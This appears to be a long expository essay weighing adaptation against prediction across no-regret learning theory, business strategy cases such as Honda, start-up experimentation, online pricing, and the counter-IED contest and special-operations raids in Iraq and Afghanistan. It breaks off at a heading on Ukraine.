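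No defense weaker than low swap regret works in general. *Strategizing against Learners in Bayesian Games* (Mansour, Mohri and colleagues, 2022) shows that for any learning algorithm that can suffer a swap regret of *R*, there is a game in which a planner beats the Stackelberg value by *R*/2 in total. *Non-manipulability and Approachability Beyond Two-Player Games* (Collina, Fullerton and colleagues, 2026) shows that a planner can sometimes manipulate a group of learners on the same side even though each has low swap regret. The group can protect itself, but its members must compute a Nash equilibrium (a set of strategies in which no member would gain by changing theirs alone) in every round, and no known method does this quickly in general games. Learners who can secretly share random numbers avoid the problem, since they can act as a single player.

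### Budgets

All these guarantees assume that acting uses up no limited resource. Suppose instead that a player can act in only 500 of 1,000 rounds, so it has to decide whether to act now or save its actions for later. Each action earns 0.5 in the first half. In the second half, either every action earns 1 or every action earns nothing, and the player doesn't know which in advance. If it uses all its actions early and the second half turns out to be rich, it earns 250 when it could have earned 500. If it saves them all and the second half is worthless, it earns nothing when it could have earned 250. The safest course is to use half the actions early, which still earns 125 less than the best possible total in either case. Doubling both the actions and the rounds doubles the shortfall to 250, so the average shortfall per round doesn't shrink as the game gets longer.

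Because of this dilemma, no player with a budget can guarantee low regret against every sequence, as Fikioris and colleagues note. Here, a forecast of whether the second half will be rich is worth at least an eighth of a point per round, however quickly the player reacts to each result.

Their new result is that such a player can still avoid manipulation. The benchmark is now a budgeted version of the Stackelberg value, in which a planner with its own budget may commit to two phases, such as spending heavily and then frugally. Their algorithm stays within its budget and prevents any planner from earning more than this value plus an amount that grows only with the square root of *T*. It also has low regret if the game divides into a few long stretches and the opponent draws its moves from a fixed mixture within each one.

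Each round, the algorithm forecasts probabilities for how much reward its actions will bring and how much of the budget they will use, then chooses the best reply the budget allows. It adjusts the forecasts so that past errors cancel out among rounds in which it gave similar replies, just as a weather forecaster who says "30%" should see rain on about 30% of those days. This falls well short of foresight, because the forecasts don't come from any understanding of the opponent and can't predict how an opponent would respond to a new move. Earlier work had already used similar forecasts to get low swap regret in problems without budgets, so adapting and predicting are less distinct than they first appear.

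A much simpler strategy may work in a particular contest. Fikioris and colleagues had shown earlier that, under a mild assumption about item values, a bidder in repeated ad auctions can avoid manipulation just by lowering its bids after overspending and raising them after underspending.

### How hard it is to plan

Planning against a learner is difficult too. *Computational Intractability of Strategizing against Online Learners* (Assos, Dagan and Rajaraman, 2025) considers a planner that knows both sides' payoffs, and knows that the learner uses Hedge and at what learning rate, so it can calculate exactly how the learner will respond to any sequence of moves. The paper proves that, unless P = NP (which would mean that every problem with easily checked solutions is also easy to solve), any planner that runs in a reasonable time must fall short of the best plan in some games by an amount that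 grows in proportion to the number of rounds.

The proof turns a version of the traveling salesman problem, in which every road has length 1 or 2, into a game. The planner's most profitable sequence of moves corresponds to a good tour of the cities. Computer scientists already knew that finding a nearly shortest tour is hard in general, so finding a nearly best plan is hard too. Su and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis have since extended the result to the family of learners that mostly follow past averages. They also showed that letting the planner use random mixtures doesn't make the task easier.

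This difficulty gives a learner only limited protection, because the difficult games are artificial ones that grow with the number of rounds, and a planner can do well without the best plan. In the Top and Bottom game, one well-timed switch was enough. A planner who understands a particular opponent's weakness may never need to solve the general problem. Efficient methods also exist for auctions, contracts, games with two actions on each side, and learners with very short memories.

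### From repeated games to real contests

The theory assumes many rounds. A government that makes five major decisions in a war, with 10 options each time, would have a Hedge bound of 0.48, or nearly half the difference between the best and worst possible outcomes. Its options would also change from one decision to the next, and the first decision might leave no others to make. A company setting prices online, or a radar jammer trying one frequency after another, comes much closer to meeting the theorems' conditions.

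Both players also need to know a good deal about payoffs. Hedge needs the payoff of every action, including those it didn't take. Exp3 needs an accurate payoff only for the action it took, but a government at war may not have even that for months. The planner in the Top and Bottom game has to know the learner's payoffs, which the learner can hide. *Leveraging Machine-Learned Advice in Strategic Interactions with No-Regret Learners* (2026) describes a learner who pretends to have different payoffs and punishes the planner for using its Stackelberg strategy until the planner gives that strategy up, even if the planner had correct advice to use it. The learner keeps its own regret low throughout.

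Almost all these results assume that both sides move once per round, so they don't cover cases where one side moves faster. Some work on unequal speeds suggests that the faster player doesn't always do better. *Convergence of Learning Dynamics in Stackelberg Games* (2019) analyzes two players who adjust their strategies gradually, one much faster than the other. The fast player settles on its best reply before the slow one has changed noticeably, which makes the fast player the follower and the slow one the leader. A leader who can commit to any mixture of strategies does at least as well as in any Nash equilibrium of the game, and often better. *Who Leads and Who Follows in Strategic Classification?* (2021) points out that if both players want to lead, each has a reason to slow down, possibly to the point where they don't interact at all.

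Whether moving first helps the slow side depends on what it can commit to. In rock-paper-scissors, if the slow side must play rock for 100 rounds while its opponent can choose a new move each round, an opponent using Hedge will average at least 0.926 out of 1, because every move can be beaten by another. A well-supplied garrison also holds one position, but its enemy may have no move that beats it.

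## 1965 to 2026: planned and emergent strategy in business

Researchers can study many more cases in business than in war. Thousands of firms make similar decisions every year, and many succeed or fail soon afterwards. Business scholars have argued since the 1960s about whether a firm should plan far ahead or act and learn.

Igor Ansoff's *Corporate Strategy* (1965) became the best-known argument for planning. In Ansoff's procedure, managers set objectives, forecast how far the present business will fall short of them, and choose new products and markets to close the gap. A bad forecast leads the firm to misjudge the gap it has to close.

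Henry Mintzberg, of McGill University, became the best-known critic of this approach. *Of strategies, deliberate and emergent* (Mintzberg and Waters, 1985) distinguishes *intended* strategy, which is the plan, from *realized* strategy, which is the pattern in what the firm actually does. *Deliberate* strategy is the part of the plan that the firm carries out. *Emergent* strategy is a pattern that forms without anyone planning it. Suppose a retailer plans to open city stores and a website. It opens the stores, drops the website, and gradually becomes a warehouse business because its neighbors keep asking to rent space. The stores are deliberate strategy and the warehousing is emergent.

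Mintzberg and Waters treat purely deliberate and purely emergent strategy as opposite ends of a scale, with real strategies in between. One of their types, the "umbrella" strategy, closely resembles mission command because in both, leaders set broad limits and let others decide what to do within them. Mintzberg argues in *Rethinking Strategic Planning Part II* that formal planning can program a strategy but can't create one, though he still wanted firms to employ planners.

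### How Honda sold motorcycles to Americans

The two camps argued most over Honda. British manufacturers' share of the US market for medium and large motorcycles fell from 11% in 1968 to 1% in 1974, when Honda had 43%. The British government asked the Boston Consulting Group (BCG) what could be done, and BCG reported in 1975. *Learning from Japan?* (Mair, 1999) compares that report with six later interpretations of Honda.

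BCG attributed Honda's success mainly to low costs. Large sales of small motorcycles in Japan had given Honda long production runs and specialized machinery, and had moved it further down the *experience curve*, a rule that unit costs fall by a fixed percentage each time a firm's cumulative output doubles. If each doubling cuts costs by 15%, a firm that has made eight times as many motorcycles as its rival (three doublings) has unit costs of 0.85³, or about 61%, of the rival's. A firm that trusts the curve can sell at a loss now to have the lowest costs later, so its pricing depends on a long-range forecast. But BCG had no figures for Honda's costs and inferred them from its falling prices.

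Richard Pascale, an American management scholar, interviewed the Honda executives themselves and published a very different account in 1984. Kihachiro Kawashima, who helped set up the American subsidiary in 1959, told him that there had been no definite strategy. The team divided its first stock equally among four models, much as the learning algorithm Hedge starts with equal weights when it has no prior information. The team expected the larger machines to sell best, but they broke down. Meanwhile, retailers outside the motorcycle trade were asking about the smallest model, the 50cc Super Cub. Honda let them sell it, and sales took off. The famous advertisements ("You meet the nicest people on a Honda") came out in 1963, after the boom had begun.

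Mintzberg used this story against Ansoff in the *Strategic Management Journal* in 1991. Ansoff had argued that planning saves time, because it lets a firm start responding before it has to, and saves money by ruling out bad moves without trying them. Mintzberg replied that a rational planner would never have tried to sell small motorcycles to Americans, and scored the match 1–0 to learning. Michael Goold, who had helped write the BCG report, objected that trial and error was useless advice for a British industry close to bankruptcy. Goold's point seems to me the better one, but it concerns which firms can afford to learn by trying and does not explain how Honda succeeded.

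Mair's own research makes the story look less like luck. Takeo Fujisawa, who ran the business side of Honda, had intended the Super Cub for the United States from the beginning, and he overruled managers who wanted to start with Europe and Asia. Honda had been selling small motorcycles through bicycle shops in Japan since 1952. The American team learned that the United States was more like Japan than they had expected, and they could act on this quickly because the company already had the product, the factory and the sales method.

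The boom ended in 1966, when monthly sales in the United States fell from an average of 20,000 to 8,000, and at times to 2,000, leaving Honda with 300,000 unsold machines. Fujisawa blamed complacency about a design that nobody had updated. The recovery came from larger motorcycles, which Honda had originally expected to sell several years earlier. BCG's and Pascale's accounts could both be largely correct, because BCG wrote mostly about the late 1960s and early 1970s and Pascale about the years around 1960.

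In *Driving through the spin on Honda's big success*, Kay (2004) thinks there is no true story to find, and that the lesson about distinctive products holds whether Honda's success was planned or accidental. That lesson may be enough for a manager with a good product, but it doesn't help anyone who wants to know how much of the success came from adapting.

A second Honda story became a standard example of speed. Around 1980, its rival Yamaha built a large factory to take the lead in the Japanese motorcycle market. Honda responded with many new models, and within eighteen months its share rose from 38% to 43% while Yamaha's fell from 37% to 23%. The first account, by BCG consultants, also mentioned massive price cuts, heavy promotion and profits from Honda's cars that helped fund the fight. Mair shows how later writers gradually reduced this account to the fast product launches. They also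 left out Honda's crises of 1954, 1966, 1969 and the early 1990s. If researchers study only the good years of winning firms, almost any habit of those firms can look like the cause of their success.

### Do faster deciders do better?

Eisenhardt (1989), in *Making Fast Strategic Decisions in High-Velocity Environments*, avoided part of this problem by including firms that were doing badly. She studied eight American microcomputer firms in 1984 and 1985 and interviewed every member of their top management teams. She timed major decisions from the first deliberate step to the commitment to act. Four firms took one and a half to four months, and the other four took six to eighteen.

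Eisenhardt found that fast deciders looked at more information and more options than slow ones, although earlier research had suggested the opposite. The fast teams followed bookings, cash, inventory and engineering progress daily or weekly, and they compared several options at once. When a firm she calls Zap needed money, it negotiated with several possible partners while pursuing bank loans, venture capital and a public offering. Its preferred partner withdrew, and it quickly made a deal with the next. A slow firm, Presidential, spent nine months on a single product option, and when that collapsed it needed another five months to find a replacement.

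Eisenhardt stresses that the fast teams relied on current information instead of forecasts, while one slow firm, Omicron, spent about six months forecasting technical trends. But two of the fast firms, Zap and Triumph, also looked ahead, mostly over short periods and to prepare alternatives. This preparation let them act sooner. Zap began looking for money because a computer model predicted that its cash would run short, and Triumph's executives planned for the worst outcome of each major decision.

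The fast firms did better afterwards. Zap's sales grew by 25% to 100% a quarter, while the slow firm Neutron went bankrupt within a year. Eisenhardt calls the evidence on performance "tenuous", and a sample of eight firms is too small to make it strong. Success might also cause speed, since executives with money and confidence have less to argue about. That can't be the whole explanation, because two of the fast firms were struggling when she studied them. Omicron improved after it replaced its slow chief executive with a quick one, but the new chief also changed several other things.

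Larger studies mostly linked faster decisions to better performance, with conditions. Judge and Miller reported in 1991 that speed went with better performance only in fast-changing industries. In *Strategic decision speed and firm performance* (2003), Baum and Wally used data collected from 318 chief executives between 1996 and 2000 and found that firms whose executives decided faster had higher growth and profits. Executives' ability could confound this result, since able executives might do well at any speed. In an earlier study of 151 firms, *Personal and Structural Determinants of the Pace of Strategic Decision-Making* (1994), Wally and Baum found that chief executives with greater cognitive ability decided faster.

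Kolev, Dykes and colleagues (2025), in *Fast or Slow?*, combined 127 studies and distinguished three kinds of speed:

| Kind of speed | Average link with performance |
|---|---|
| Making decisions | 0.21 |
| Carrying them out | 0.22 |
| Responding to competitive challenges | 0.10 |

If these figures are read as correlations, decision speed accounts for about 4% of the variation in performance and response speed for about 1%. Of the three, speed in responding to a rival is the closest to what Boyd had in mind, and it has the weakest relationship with performance.

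An average can also hide cases in which speed does harm. Shepherd, Mooi and colleagues (2020), in *Deciding Fast*, asked one senior executive at each of 117 British firms how quickly the firm had made a recent strategic decision, and another how good it had turned out to be. Across the whole sample, speed made no clear difference. In fast-changing markets, quicker decisions were better where there were plenty of resources and room to grow, but worse where resources were scarce.

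Shepherd and colleagues measured scarcity on a scale with one end that reads "a false step can mean the company's undoing". Their result is therefore consistent with the idea that fast adaptation helps only a side that can survive its mistakes, and it supports Goold's objection about the British motorcycle industry. But the evidence comes from one survey of medium-sized firms, in which insiders judged their own decisions, and a sample of 117 is small for detecting an effect that depends on speed, change and resources together.

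Surveys of existing firms also miss those that failed because they hurried. Perlow, Okhuysen and Repenning (2002), in *The speed trap*, spent 19 months observing an internet start-up where quick decisions created pressure for even quicker ones. Shepherd and colleagues report that it went bankrupt. They also cite Forbes's finding that new firms that decided quickly were less likely to survive. Forbes's *Managerial Determinants of Decision Speed in New Ventures* (2005), a study of 98 internet start-ups, found that older founders and those who had started firms before decided faster, so inexperience is not an obvious explanation for the failures.

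### Planning in uncertain markets

Organizations that plan also tend to perform better. *Does Strategic Planning Improve Organizational Performance?* combined 87 correlations from 31 studies and found a moderate positive link. Hamann, Halw and Guenther (2023) analyzed 183 samples in *Meta‐analysis of the corporate planning–organizational performance relationship* and found the link was stronger for organizations facing high uncertainty than for those in stable environments.

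This finding is hard to reconcile with the view that planning matters less when the future is hard to predict. Planners in uncertain markets may prepare for several outcomes, as Triumph did, or planning may help departments coordinate even when the forecast is wrong. The studies measure how much firms plan, which is weak evidence of whether their predictions come true. Hamann and colleagues also warn that the results depend on how researchers measure planning and performance.

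Speed and planning are both associated with success, so firms don't seem to face a simple choice between them. Well-run firms may do more of both. Executives at successful firms may also remember their decisions as quicker and better planned than they were.

### Tests and theories in start-ups

An *A/B test* shows two versions of a web page or product to randomly chosen users and compares the results, so a firm can learn which version works better without having to predict it. *Experimentation and Startup Performance* (Koning, Hasan and Chatterji, 2019) tracked 35,000 start-ups between 2015 and 2018. Only 7.6% used A/B testing software at the start. Adoption was associated with 11% more page views and a 9% to 18% higher rate of new products. Adopters were also more likely to have either very high traffic or none. Young adopters in particular failed sooner, which may benefit founders whose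 ideas are hopeless.

The later published version, *Experimentation and Start-up Performance*, puts the improvement in performance at 30% to 100% after a year of use. The gap between 11% and 100% suggests that the estimate depends heavily on the method of measurement. Koning and colleagues also did not assign the software at random. They could follow the same firm before and after it adopted testing, but a firm may adopt testing around the time it hires better managers or starts to grow.

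Growth makes testing more useful, because a test needs visitors. A common rule of thumb is that each version needs about

16*p*(1 − *p*)/*d*²

visitors, where *p* is the share who sign up and *d* is the difference the firm wants to detect. If 5% of visitors sign up and the firm wants to detect a rise to 6%, it needs about 7,600 visitors per version, or 15,200 in all. A site with 10,000 visitors a day has them in a day and a half. A site with 100 a day needs five months, however quickly its managers make decisions.

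Koning and colleagues found that firms with experienced managers benefited most, probably because those managers had better ideas to test. To illustrate how much the quality of ideas could matter, suppose a test approves 80% of good ideas and 5% of bad ones.

| Ideas tested | Share that are good | Good ideas approved | Bad ideas approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10% | 8 | 4.5 |
| 200 | 10% | 16 | 9 |
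| 100 | 30% | 24 | 3.5 |

Doubling the pace of testing doubles both the number of good ideas approved and the number of mistakes. Choosing better ideas to test triples the number of good ideas approved and reduces the mistakes. Judging what will probably work is a form of prediction, so better prediction can make each round of feedback more useful.

Arnaldo Camuffo and colleagues came closer to testing this directly in a randomized trial of 116 Italian start-ups, published in 2020. All the founders attended ten training sessions on getting feedback from the market, but one group also learned to write down a theory of why their idea should work, derive predictions from it and test them rigorously. That group performed better and was more likely to switch to a different idea. Since both groups had learned to seek feedback, the advantage must have come from the extra training, but it can't be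 credited to prediction alone because the training combined theories with stricter tests. Camuffo and colleagues later repeated the experiment in four trials with 759 firms, and founders taught this method were more likely to abandon their ideas.

The start-up evidence therefore supports using feedback, and probably also making predictions to use it better. None of these studies varied speed while holding the quality of feedback and ideas constant.

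### When one shop reprices faster

Online pricing comes closer to a contest of pure reaction speed. Zach Brown and Alexander MacKay studied online retailers selling the same allergy medicines. Some retailers could change their prices within hours, while others did so weekly. The faster retailers charged less, but in Brown and MacKay's model, both kinds of retailer charge more than they would if they all set prices at the same pace.

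For example, suppose two shops have no costs, and each sells 40 − 3*p* + 2*q* packets a day, where *p* is its own price in dollars and *q* is its rival's. If they set prices at the same time, each does best by charging $10 and earns $300 a day. Now suppose one shop sets its price for the week and the other can respond within the hour. The fast shop's best price is (40 + 2*q*)/6. The slow shop knows that if it cuts its price, the fast one will follow and the cut will win few customers, so it raises its price to about $11.43. The fast shop then charges $10.48, which is less than the slow shop's price but more than either charged before.

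| | Slow shop's price | Fast shop's price | Slow shop's profit | Fast shop's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same speed | $10.00 | $10.00 | $300 | $300 |
| Different speeds | $11.43 | $10.48 | $305 | $329 |

The fast shop earns more without predicting anything, because it can see the price it has to beat. The slow shop needs foresight to work out how its rival will respond, but it also earns a little more. Customers pay for both gains. In the real data, the faster retailers may also have charged less because their costs were lower, so the price gap alone doesn't show how much speed contributed.

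In the example, the slow shop would be unwise to buy faster software. If it could also reprice every hour, neither shop could commit to a price for the week. Unless their programs learned to avoid undercutting each other, both would go back to charging $10, and the formerly slow shop would lose about $5 a day.

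## 2003 to 2021: insurgents and armies in Iraq and Afghanistan

In Iraq and Afghanistan, small armed groups fought the best-equipped army in the world, and each side kept changing its methods in response to the other. American soldiers often learned of a change in the enemy's methods only when a bomb went off, whereas an online shop can see a rival's new price within the hour.

According to NDU Press (2018), no senior American in Washington or Baghdad foresaw an organized insurgency when full-scale combat in Iraq ended in late April 2003. Within a year, insurgents held the city of Fallujah.

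### The roadside-bomb race

The insurgents' most effective weapon was the improvised explosive device (IED), a homemade bomb usually hidden in or beside a road. Shell (2017), in *How the IED Won*, attributes more than 3,500 American deaths to these bombs, about 60% of American deaths in Iraq and half of those in Afghanistan. Shell is a US Navy bomb-disposal officer who served in both wars.

*Insurgent Learning* (Trebbi, Weese and colleagues, 2017) describes how the two sides responded to each other. The United States spent $2.3 billion on a jammer to block bombs that insurgents set off with two-way radios and garage-door openers, and the insurgents switched to other triggers. Another common trigger was a pressure plate, which set off a bomb when a vehicle drove over it. The Americans began pushing a roller ahead of the vehicle so that the bomb would destroy the cheap roller instead. The insurgents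 then buried the explosive a short distance before the plate, so that when the roller hit the plate, the bomb exploded under the vehicle behind it. This whole exchange took place in 2006 and 2007.

Insurgents also studied how soldiers behaved. Garrett-Rempel's review *Chad C. Serena. It Takes More than a Network* (2014) quotes a soldier in Baghdad who said insurgents would set off one car bomb to see how long the Americans took to arrive, and could then time a second bomb to hit them. Like Takenaka's plain serve against the robot Ace, the tactic worked because the other side responded the same way each time.

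*Warfighter Support* (2009), a report by GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, notes that no single body coordinated the Pentagon's work against improvised bombs (IEDs) before 2006. In 2006 the Pentagon created the Joint IED Defeat Organization, or JIEDDO, from an Army task force set up in 2003. By 2008 JIEDDO had 3,000 people and could deliver new equipment in months, while ordinary military purchasing took years. DVIDS's *General Sees Progress in Counter-IED Fight* reports that from fiscal 2006 to 2010 the United States spent $5.4 billion on attacking bomb-making networks and nearly $9.5 billion on detecting bombs. Bomb-resistant vehicles cost another $50 billion. The insurgents' bombs cost between five and several hundred dollars each.

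Shell's figures on the results are mixed:

| Measure | Early | Later |
|---|---|---|
| Bombs found and cleared, both wars | 40% | 60% (end of 2011) |
| Attacks needed to cause one casualty, Iraq | 5 | 20 |
| Attacks needed to cause one casualty, Afghanistan | 14 | 11 (2010) |

Lieutenant General Michael Oates, then head of JIEDDO, was less positive about detection, saying the rate had "hung at about 50 percent" in both wars since 2004. Shell and Oates could both be right if the rate rose before 2004 and again after Oates spoke. Shell's figures are harder to reconcile with those of Trebbi and colleagues, who used military records of bombs in Afghanistan from 2006 to 2014. Troops neutralized 43,420 bombs and another 36,681 exploded. The share neutralized, about 54%, did not change substantially over the eight years.

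Even the improvement in bomb detection that Shell reports would have cost the insurgents little. If the share of bombs that troops find rises from 40% to 60%, insurgents must plant 2.5 bombs for each one that explodes, up from 1.67. At Shell's price of $265 a bomb, the cost per explosion rises from about $440 to $660, and one such bomb could disable a $525,000 armored vehicle. Better armor and jammers saved many lives in Iraq, but they didn't make the bombs too expensive to use.

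American spending may have helped even though the detonation rate stayed steady. In a model by Trebbi and colleagues, an attack succeeds with probability *A*/(*A* + *D*), where *A* is the insurgents' capability and *D* is the defenders', so the probability stays the same if both double. They argue that more of the bombs would probably have exploded if the spending had not continued. This is plausible, but nobody can observe how the war would have gone without it.

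Their model also has each side learning from the other's investments, which helps the poorer side. If the government has ten times the insurgents' resources, the insurgents have ten times as much to learn from. To keep its ten-to-one lead, the government must also gain ten times as much from learning as they do, so it has to learn 100 times as much as they do from each dollar the other side invests. The model predicts a constant success rate only if the government learns at exactly that rate, so the steady success rate in Afghanistan would have been something of a coincidence.

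JIEDDO also had trouble finding out which of its projects worked. House investigators concluded that this was "impossible to demonstrate", according to *House Questions Joint IED Success Claims* (2008). JIEDDO cited the growing number of bombs needed to cause a casualty as evidence of success, but the investigators pointed out that better surveillance and more tips from local people could also explain the increase. In 2010 GAO found that JIEDDO still had no reliable measure of its effectiveness. Military Times' *Effectiveness of some counter-IED efforts unproved, Pentagon report finds* (2016) reports that a later audit found JIEDDO's successor had not established whether more than $100 million of equipment worked. The Army had disbanded the field team that reported on how well such equipment performed. JIEDDO could act quickly but not learn quickly, like a learning algorithm that makes many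 moves before seeing any payoffs. The insurgents often filmed their attacks and could see at once whether a bomb had worked.

### Why small groups adapted, and what held them back

OODA Loop's *The Evolution of Improvised Explosive Devices* reports that American intelligence estimated about 100 bomb cells were operating in Iraq. A cell typically had no more than five to ten members, with separate jobs such as raising money, building the bomb and setting it off. Many worked for whichever insurgent group hired them. A cell this independent could try a new trigger without waiting for approval from a headquarters. Unlike units under mission command, these cells often had no common training or aim.

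Insurgents also copied good designs, sometimes from groups in other countries. Trebbi and colleagues report that insurgents in southern Thailand modeled recent bombs on designs from Iraq, and that the Irish Republican Army passed detailed bomb-making information to groups in Colombia, Palestine and Spain.

A movement's methods can improve even if no one learns. Suppose 50 cells use a careful method and have a 90% chance of surviving each month, while another 50 use a careless one and have a 70% chance. After six months, about 27 careful cells and 6 careless ones remain. The careful share has risen from 50% to 82%, although no cell has changed its method. The movement can survive mistakes that destroy individual cells, but it has lost two thirds of them, so it can adapt this way only if it keeps finding recruits.

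Political scientist Michael Kenney uses the term *competitive adaptation* for the way illegal networks and the agencies that pursue them learn from each other. *"Dark Networks" and Extremist Adaptation* (Kenney 2016) applies this idea to al-Muhajiroun, a British extremist network. From 3,000 news reports and over eighty interviews, Kenney and his coauthors found that the network responded to police pressure by changing from a structure centered on its founder to local clusters connected by several leaders. After that, removing a leader disrupted the network only temporarily. Kenney sees the same pattern in the war on drugs, where attacks on the big cartels left smaller groups that were harder to eliminate. However, al-Muhajiroun specialized in provocative demonstrations, which require less coordination than a military campaign.

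Groups that want to do more than survive need some central control. Shapiro (2013), in *The Business Habits of Highly Effective Terrorists*, argues that leaders must control how much violence their followers commit, because too much can hurt the cause as badly as too little. To do so, leaders send messages and keep records, which help intelligence agencies find them, so tighter control usually means less secrecy. For example, the leaders of al-Qaeda in Iraq kept spreadsheets of salary payments to hundreds of fighters.

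Al-Qaeda in Iraq failed to control violence. In 2006 the people of Anbar province turned against it, partly because it attacked civilians who disagreed with it. Chad Serena's book *It Takes More than a Network* argues that the Iraqi insurgency's early strengths became weaknesses. As Garrett-Rempel summarizes it, rivalry between groups at first encouraged new tactics, but later the groups fought each other and stopped learning effectively. One Sunni group, the Anbar Revenge Brigade, decided to rid its area of al-Qaeda's operatives. No cell could restore the insurgency's popular support, even though individual cells could find ways around jammers.

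Serena thinks the Afghan insurgents adapted better because they were less divided. They used foreign fighters without letting them take over, and they could enforce codes of conduct.

### The intervals between fatal attacks

Johnson, Carran and colleagues (2011), a team led by the physicist Neil Johnson, looked for a mathematical pattern in this race. In the journal *Science*, they reported that the time between fatal attacks in a province indicates how fast later ones will come. An earlier version, *Dynamic Red Queen explains patterns in fatal insurgent attacks* (2011), explains the method. For each province, they listed the days on which insurgents killed at least one coalition soldier, and fitted the gaps between those days to

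τₙ = τ₁*n*⁻ᵇ.

Here τ₁ is the first gap, τₙ is the *n*th, and *b* measures how quickly the gaps shrink. If the first gap is 100 days and *b* is 0.5, the fourth gap is 50 days and the hundredth is 10. If *b* is 0, the gaps stay the same, and if *b* is negative, they grow. The curve has the same form as the experience curve that BCG applied to Honda. With *b* at 0.5, the gap shrinks by about 29% each time *n* doubles.

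Johnson and colleagues explain the curve as a race between a "Red Queen" (the insurgents) and a "Blue King" (the coalition military). The insurgents' lead grows by one step when they get ahead and shrinks by one when the military catches up. If each step is as random as a coin toss, the typical size of the lead after *n* steps is about √*n*. They assume that fatal days become more frequent in proportion to the lead, so the gaps between those days shrink in proportion to 1/√*n*, which makes *b* equal to 0.5. The value of *b* would stay near 0 if the military always caught up immediately, and would equal 1 if it never responded, because the lead would then grow at every step. The fitted values varied widely around 0.5.

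They also found that, across Afghan provinces, *b* was close to 0.91 log₁₀τ₁ − 1.25, so the first gap alone was enough to forecast all the later ones. A first gap of 100 days gives a *b* of 0.57 and a tenth gap of about 27 days. For the provinces they tested, even the worst forecasts had the right order of magnitude.

Part of this relationship may come from the fitting method. The relationship implies that the provinces' curves all pass near the same point, a gap of about 24 days at around *n* = 13. When researchers fit these curves as straight lines on a logarithmic scale, each line passes through the average of its data. If the averages are similar, a line that starts higher has to fall more steeply, whatever caused the deaths.

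The race explanation is weaker than the forecasts. It allows *b* to take any value from 0 to more than 1, so it rules out little. The gaps could also shrink because more soldiers were on patrol or more insurgents had joined, without either side adapting. Johnson and colleagues reply that troop numbers would have had to change in a very specific way from province to province to produce the pattern. The blog post *Predicting insurgent attacks with power laws, oh my* describes the whole exercise as curve fitting and asks "where was the prediction?"

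Only about half the provinces had enough fatal days to fit a curve. The forecasts also require a stable pattern, as The Monkey Cage (2011) points out. In Iraq the pattern broke around the time of the 2007 American troop surge, and the gaps generally lengthened afterward. The formula could not have predicted this reversal, which was the change commanders most needed to know about.

### From 18 raids a month to 300

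General Stanley McChrystal took over Joint Special Operations Command, which runs units such as Delta Force, in the fall of 2003. He describes how it sped up in Brookings' *The Evolution of Joint Special Operations Command* (2013). Its decision cycle had five steps:

- *Find*: identify a target.
- *Fix*: establish where the target is right now.
- *Finish*: capture or kill the target.
- *Exploit*: get information from the prisoners, phones and papers taken in the raid.
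- *Analyze*: work out what the information means and use it to find the next target.

When McChrystal arrived, his forces were already excellent at raids. But they sent captured papers and computers to headquarters in sandbags or garbage bags, which piled up unopened, often for weeks. Different agencies handled different steps and lost time and information at each handover. It could take two weeks to launch a second raid based on what the forces had found in the first, and faster raids would have saved only hours.

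McChrystal brought people from the different agencies together and got more aerial video. With a drone watching the surroundings, 20 soldiers could carry out a raid that had required 120. By 2006 his force could raid one place, study what it found there, and use it to raid two more places the same night. The force carried out 18 raids in August 2004 and 300 in August 2006. McChrystal says that the share of raids that found their target also rose, though he gives no figure.

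Some of the work remained slow. To find Abu Musab al-Zarqawi, the leader of al-Qaeda in Iraq, interrogators talked to one prisoner for weeks before he helped them locate Zarqawi's spiritual adviser. American forces killed Zarqawi in June 2006. But he had wanted to start a civil war between Sunni and Shia Muslims, and McChrystal says he had arguably succeeded by then, with the bombing of a Shia mosque in Samarra earlier that year. Iraq was still descending into civil war in the month of the 300 raids.

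The essay *A new model of organization?* (2017) doubts that McChrystal's approach would work everywhere. Its example is the American decision to fight in Vietnam, which was based on wrong information and assessments. Letting local units act faster would not have corrected that decision.

### Al-Qaeda in Iraq's decline and return

According to Shell, bomb attacks in Iraq began to fall steeply in June 2007. The surge, which raised American troop numbers by 15%, had begun six months earlier. Sunni tribesmen were also increasingly siding with the Americans against al-Qaeda, a movement known as the Awakening. Over 18 months, operations against bomb-making networks killed or captured 691 "high-value terrorists". Shell admits that it is hard to separate the effects of the surge, the Awakening and these operations.

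Raids had reached 300 a month some ten months before the attacks fell, which suggests that raids alone were not enough. They may still have weakened al-Qaeda gradually. The Awakening probably made raids more effective too, because local people who had changed sides could identify insurgents. Attacks may also have fallen because Sunni and Shia residents of Baghdad had by then fled or been driven from many mixed neighborhoods, leaving less to fight over. In *Testing the Surge* (2012), Stephen Biddle, Jeffrey Friedman and Jacob Shapiro argue that the surge and the Awakening were both necessary for the fall in violence.

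Al-Qaeda in Iraq survived and later became the Islamic State. American troops left Iraq in December 2011. The Iraqi government alienated many Sunnis, and the civil war in Syria gave the group room to grow. In August 2013 Shapiro wrote that terrorist organizations would never be more than a "tolerable nuisance" as long as intelligence and police agencies stayed vigilant. Ten months later the Islamic State captured Mosul, one of Iraq's largest cities.

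Shapiro's argument about secrecy may still be correct, because a group that governs a city has less need to hide. Territory also let the Islamic State make weapons on what Shell calls a "near industrial scale", and the group fitted grenades to hobby drones. Iraqi forces with American air support needed nine months to retake Mosul.

### The Taliban victory

The Taliban entered Kabul on August 15, 2021, nine days after capturing their first provincial capital. The United States was completing a withdrawal it had agreed to in February 2020. Many Afghan garrisons surrendered after negotiations, with little fighting.

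The Taliban's ability to adapt is part of the explanation, since billions of dollars of American equipment had not reduced the share of Taliban bombs that exploded. But it can't explain why the government collapsed so suddenly in 2021. The Afghan army had depended on American air support and maintenance contractors, and corruption had cost the government much of its support. The Americans had also reduced their casualties partly by handing the fighting over to Afghan forces. When they did so in 2012, bomb attacks on those forces rose by 124%, according to Shell.

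Sanctuary helped the Taliban as well. Their leaders could live in Pakistan, mostly out of reach of American raids, much as MiG pilots in the Korean War could escape across the Chinese border. These leaders rarely had to respond at the pace of the raids in Afghanistan, however many there were, and the Taliban could replace local commanders and wait.

Waiting suited the Taliban better than it suited the United States. In 2017 Shell thought the United States was unlikely to succeed in Afghanistan in the time it could keep up a campaign requiring so many troops. In effect, the Taliban were relying on a long-range forecast that the Americans would leave first. They did not need to predict when or why, and the forecast proved correct. But a movement that just refused to give up would have behaved much the same, so the Taliban's victory is weak evidence that their leaders had unusual foresight.

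## 2022 to 2026: Ukraine, Iran and AI-assisted targeting

Since Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022, the two armies have raced to counter each other's drones and jammers, much as insurgents and American forces did over roadside bombs. But both sides in this war are states with factories, and a drone's camera often immediately shows its pilot whether an attack worked.

### How long a new weapon lasts

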